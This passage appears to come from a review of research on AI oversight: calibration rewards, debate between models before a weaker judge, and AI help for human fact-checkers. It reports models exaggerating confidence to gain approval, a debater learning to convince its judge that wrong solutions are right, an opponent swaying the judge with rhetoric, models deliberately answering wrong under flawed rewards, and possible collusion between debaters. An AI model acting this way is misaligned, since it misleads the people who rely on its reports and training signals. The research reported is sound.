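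The conflict arises because the agent values approval even for actions the principal would want to refuse. In the patch example, rewards that matched the developer's costs removed this conflict.

A principal that can't change the agent's stake can raise the threshold instead. If approval is worth 0.01 to the agent and the principal wants to approve only changes with at least an 80% chance, it can require a report of at least 90%. An agent whose change has an 85% chance will claim 90%, but one whose change has a 75% chance would lose more by claiming 90% than approval is worth. The principal then makes the right decisions even though some reports are false. This stops working when approval is worth more than 0.04. If it is worth 0.09, the agent will claim 100% for any change with more than a 70% chance, so no threshold can separate the changes the principal wants from the rest. The method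 also requires the stake to be the same for every action.

The experiment in the same paper used this incentive to select answers, without training a model. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, gave up to 32 responses to each of 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. Lovén and colleagues calculated the model's confidence in each response from the probabilities it had assigned to the words. For each question, a program with access to the correct answers then picked the response with the highest sum of a Brier score and a bonus for confidence above a threshold. The experiment covered 540 configurations, which combined six response counts, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds.

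Without a bonus, picking from 32 responses instead of taking the first one halved the average Brier penalty, from about 0.55 to 0.27. With the largest bonus, the penalty was 41% higher than with none. The confidence of the chosen responses also bunched just above the threshold. When the threshold was 70%, 66% of the chosen responses to questions that the model got right less than 70% of the time had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the program had only one response to choose from. All five predictions that Lovén and colleagues tested also held for two other open models, Gemma 2 and Yi, though the prediction that exaggeration grows with the bonus held less strongly.

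The direction of these results was almost inevitable, because the program gave a bonus to the responses that it then picked more often. The experiment shows how much such a bonus can distort confidence, but not whether a model trained with the bonus would learn to exaggerate, which Lovén and colleagues leave to future work. They also revised two of their five tests after finalizing the original plan, and archived both versions. An earlier attempt to use the model's stated confidence had failed because the model stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected responses and 95% in the rest, whether or not they were right.

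### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Developers can make a model's stated confidence much more informative by training for it. Damani and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence, and rewarded it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty in either case. This is Othman and Sandholm's rule with the choice of answer as the action, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

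The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the correct answer would often be uncertain. The training program had access to the correct answers. The table compares the original model with one trained only for correctness and one trained with the combined reward. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence.

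| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained on correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. The model trained on correctness alone had an error of 0.37, which is what a model would get if it always claimed certainty and was right 63% of the time. On mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

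A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model that was right 62% of the time would have no calibration error if it gave 62% confidence for every answer. Damani and colleagues therefore measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one. The figure was 69% with the combined reward and 50%, no better than chance, with training on correctness alone. Confidence under the combined reward was thus informative about individual answers, but it left many errors undetected and was off by 21 points on average on unfamiliar datasets.

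The balance between the two parts of the reward matters, as the theory predicts. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty but still gives 1 point for a correct answer, a model that has a 40% chance of being right and reports it honestly has an expected reward of 0.40 − 2 × 0.24, or −0.08. It would score higher, about 0, by writing nonsense and reporting a confidence of zero. The same is true of every question on which its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

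Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the reward avoids this problem completely only if the weight on the Brier penalty is at most 1. They also allow the bonus for a correct answer to vary with the stated confidence. Their general condition is that the rewards come from a proper score and a correct answer never earns a lower reward than a wrong one, which is essentially the condition for a principal who follows the max decision rule.

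Damani and colleagues tried rewards that break the condition but found no clear evidence that models exploited them on realistic datasets. Tan and colleagues later found such evidence in experiments with HotpotQA and two collections of mathematics problems. Under badly balanced rewards, models could learn to answer some questions wrong deliberately, while rewards that met the condition resisted this. Among rewards that met the condition, those that punished overconfidence more than underconfidence tended to produce less confident models, and the reverse also held. A developer worried about confident mistakes could therefore choose a reward that punishes overconfidence more.

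In later work, *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the same reward to train models to consider a distribution of possible answers.

None of these experiments includes a rater. Each model judges its own answer, and the developer already has the correct one. The experiments are good evidence that, when somebody knows the correct answer, training can achieve what Othman and Sandholm's rule is designed to do, but they don't show what happens when the reward depends on another judge's assessment.

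### Giving a weaker judge a critic

Debate is one way to help a judge who can't easily check an answer. One AI proposes a solution, another acts as a critic and looks for faults in it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (May 2026), without training any of the models. They measured only whether the critic improved the judge's verdicts.

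The researchers used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, because a program could check every answer. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and the judge was a model that was worse at solving the problems. In the comparison condition, which they call consultancy, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

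| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this gap alone can't explain when debate helps. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge at this.

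The judge also had to check what the critic said. In one programming problem, the proposer's code accepted any total of at least n for a tree with n nodes, although the minimum was 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and approved the code. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case with three nodes and a total of 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge checked this case and changed its verdict.

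In another problem, the critic correctly said that the code failed when n was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the code handled this case separately and approved it. When this judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% with one. The judges in the three successful pairs still did their own checking in more than 90% of the cases where they reached a correct verdict with a critic.

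Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so one independent critique may be enough for a developer who only needs better verdicts. For two of the successful pairs, the gain came mostly from rejecting wrong answers, which matters most if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. For the Opus pair, the gain came mostly from accepting right answers.

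Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank but did not disappear when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. More importantly, these critics had not been rewarded for persuading the judge. Training could make their criticism more useful or only more persuasive.

### Training models on the judge's verdict

Google DeepMind tested the effects of training in August 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments in which a language model judged solutions to mathematics problems and its verdict was the training reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy and to train a separate model for comparison.

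When a single model, called Alice, submitted solutions directly to the judge, its reward rose throughout training. Its true accuracy soon peaked and then fell, because Alice was learning to convince the judge that wrong solutions were correct. This happened in every version the team tried.

The team then added an opponent, Bob, to argue against Alice's solution whether or not it was correct. Alice's accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training on the judge's verdicts alone and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers. If those two figures had been 60% and 80%, for example, debate would have reached 69%.

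Bob also learned to use rhetoric to sway the judge. The transcripts contain real objections, but also bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that did not limit the length of Bob's visible argument. The team had to impose a limit to get its main results, and acknowledges that the limit may also have cut off some valid criticism.

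Bob is the closest thing in this experiment to a rater's assistant. Its reward depended on the judge's verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct, so a bad argument that persuaded the judge earned as much as a good one. Hudson's competing forecasters, by contrast, were scored on actual outcomes. The experiment therefore supports competition as a partial defense when nobody can supply the truth during training, as long as the developer limits how much the opponent can say to the judge.

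The tasks were limited to competition mathematics. The team cares only about the quality of Alice's first answer because it would keep nothing else after training, so it can tolerate a dishonest Bob as long as Alice improves. A developer who wanted to show Bob's criticism to human raters would have to care about Bob's honesty too. Debate also depends on both models trying to win, and two models that colluded could easily fool the judge.

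### Fact-checking help for human raters

Human raters may also trust an assistant too much or too little. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on Google DeepMind's work, described an assistant that was better at checking facts than the raters it helped but worse than experts. Researchers could then use the experts' judgments to test whether the assistant brought the raters closer to the truth. Bridgers warned that even if an assistant raises raters' average accuracy, they may do worse than they would have alone in the cases where it is wrong.

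Bridgers had no results then, but *Human-AI Complementarity* later reported some. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users, and treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct. The AI assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and unaided individual human raters judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

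The researchers then tested ten conditions, with about 72 raters in each, to see what kind of help improved verdicts on those 280 difficult sentences. The table compares three of the conditions.

| What the rater saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
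| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of about 45% follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.) The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but hurt so much when it was wrong that the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong, and was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Raters who saw AI arguments for both verdicts did no better than those with no help, perhaps because they had twice as much to read.

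In a larger follow-up, the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence. Accuracy across all the sentences reached 91.3%, higher than either the AI or the raters achieved alone. The researchers chose the AI's confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

The benefit didn't last into a later round, when the pool of raters had more experience and individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy. An assistant trained to help beginners might therefore need retraining as they improve.

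Paying raters for accuracy also didn't stop them from relying too heavily on the AI's reasoning and verdicts when these were wrong. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without help, raters were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% accurate without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers trained the assistant to imitate fact-checks written by skilled people, and used those people's preferences to choose which of its outputs to show. No version learned from the verdicts it helped to produce. The study therefore measures the value of different kinds of help, but does not directly test how an assistant would behave if its reward depended on the rater. Still, the most persuasive help did the most damage when it was wrong, which is a reason for caution.

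### When research strengthens a wrong belief

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants gave their initial view, saw an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, judged against answers that experts had verified.

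Half the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. This group got 73% of the questions right and the other group got 74%, which is no real difference. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. When they found no evidence against the answer, many took that as confirmation. One participant, faced with a wrong answer to a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts also thought that, for the questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

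In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. When people also saw the model's arguments for both answers, they were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model alone. Neither experiment trained an assistant, and both tested simple forms of help on people who knew little about the subjects, so they don't rule out that better methods could help.

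Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. This suggests that many answered the questions they knew on their own and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

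That strategy can produce impressive results without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. If a model is right 75% of the time, including on the questions the person doesn't know, the two together will score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 85%. The person has caught none of the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and would do no better at catching the errors of a model that knew more than they did on every question.

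A rater can reach the correct verdict without finding the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies score only whether the judge accepted or rejected a solution, so a judge who rejects a faulty proof for a flaw it doesn't contain is still scored as correct. Their collection of expert-annotated mistakes lets researchers check the judge's reason as well.
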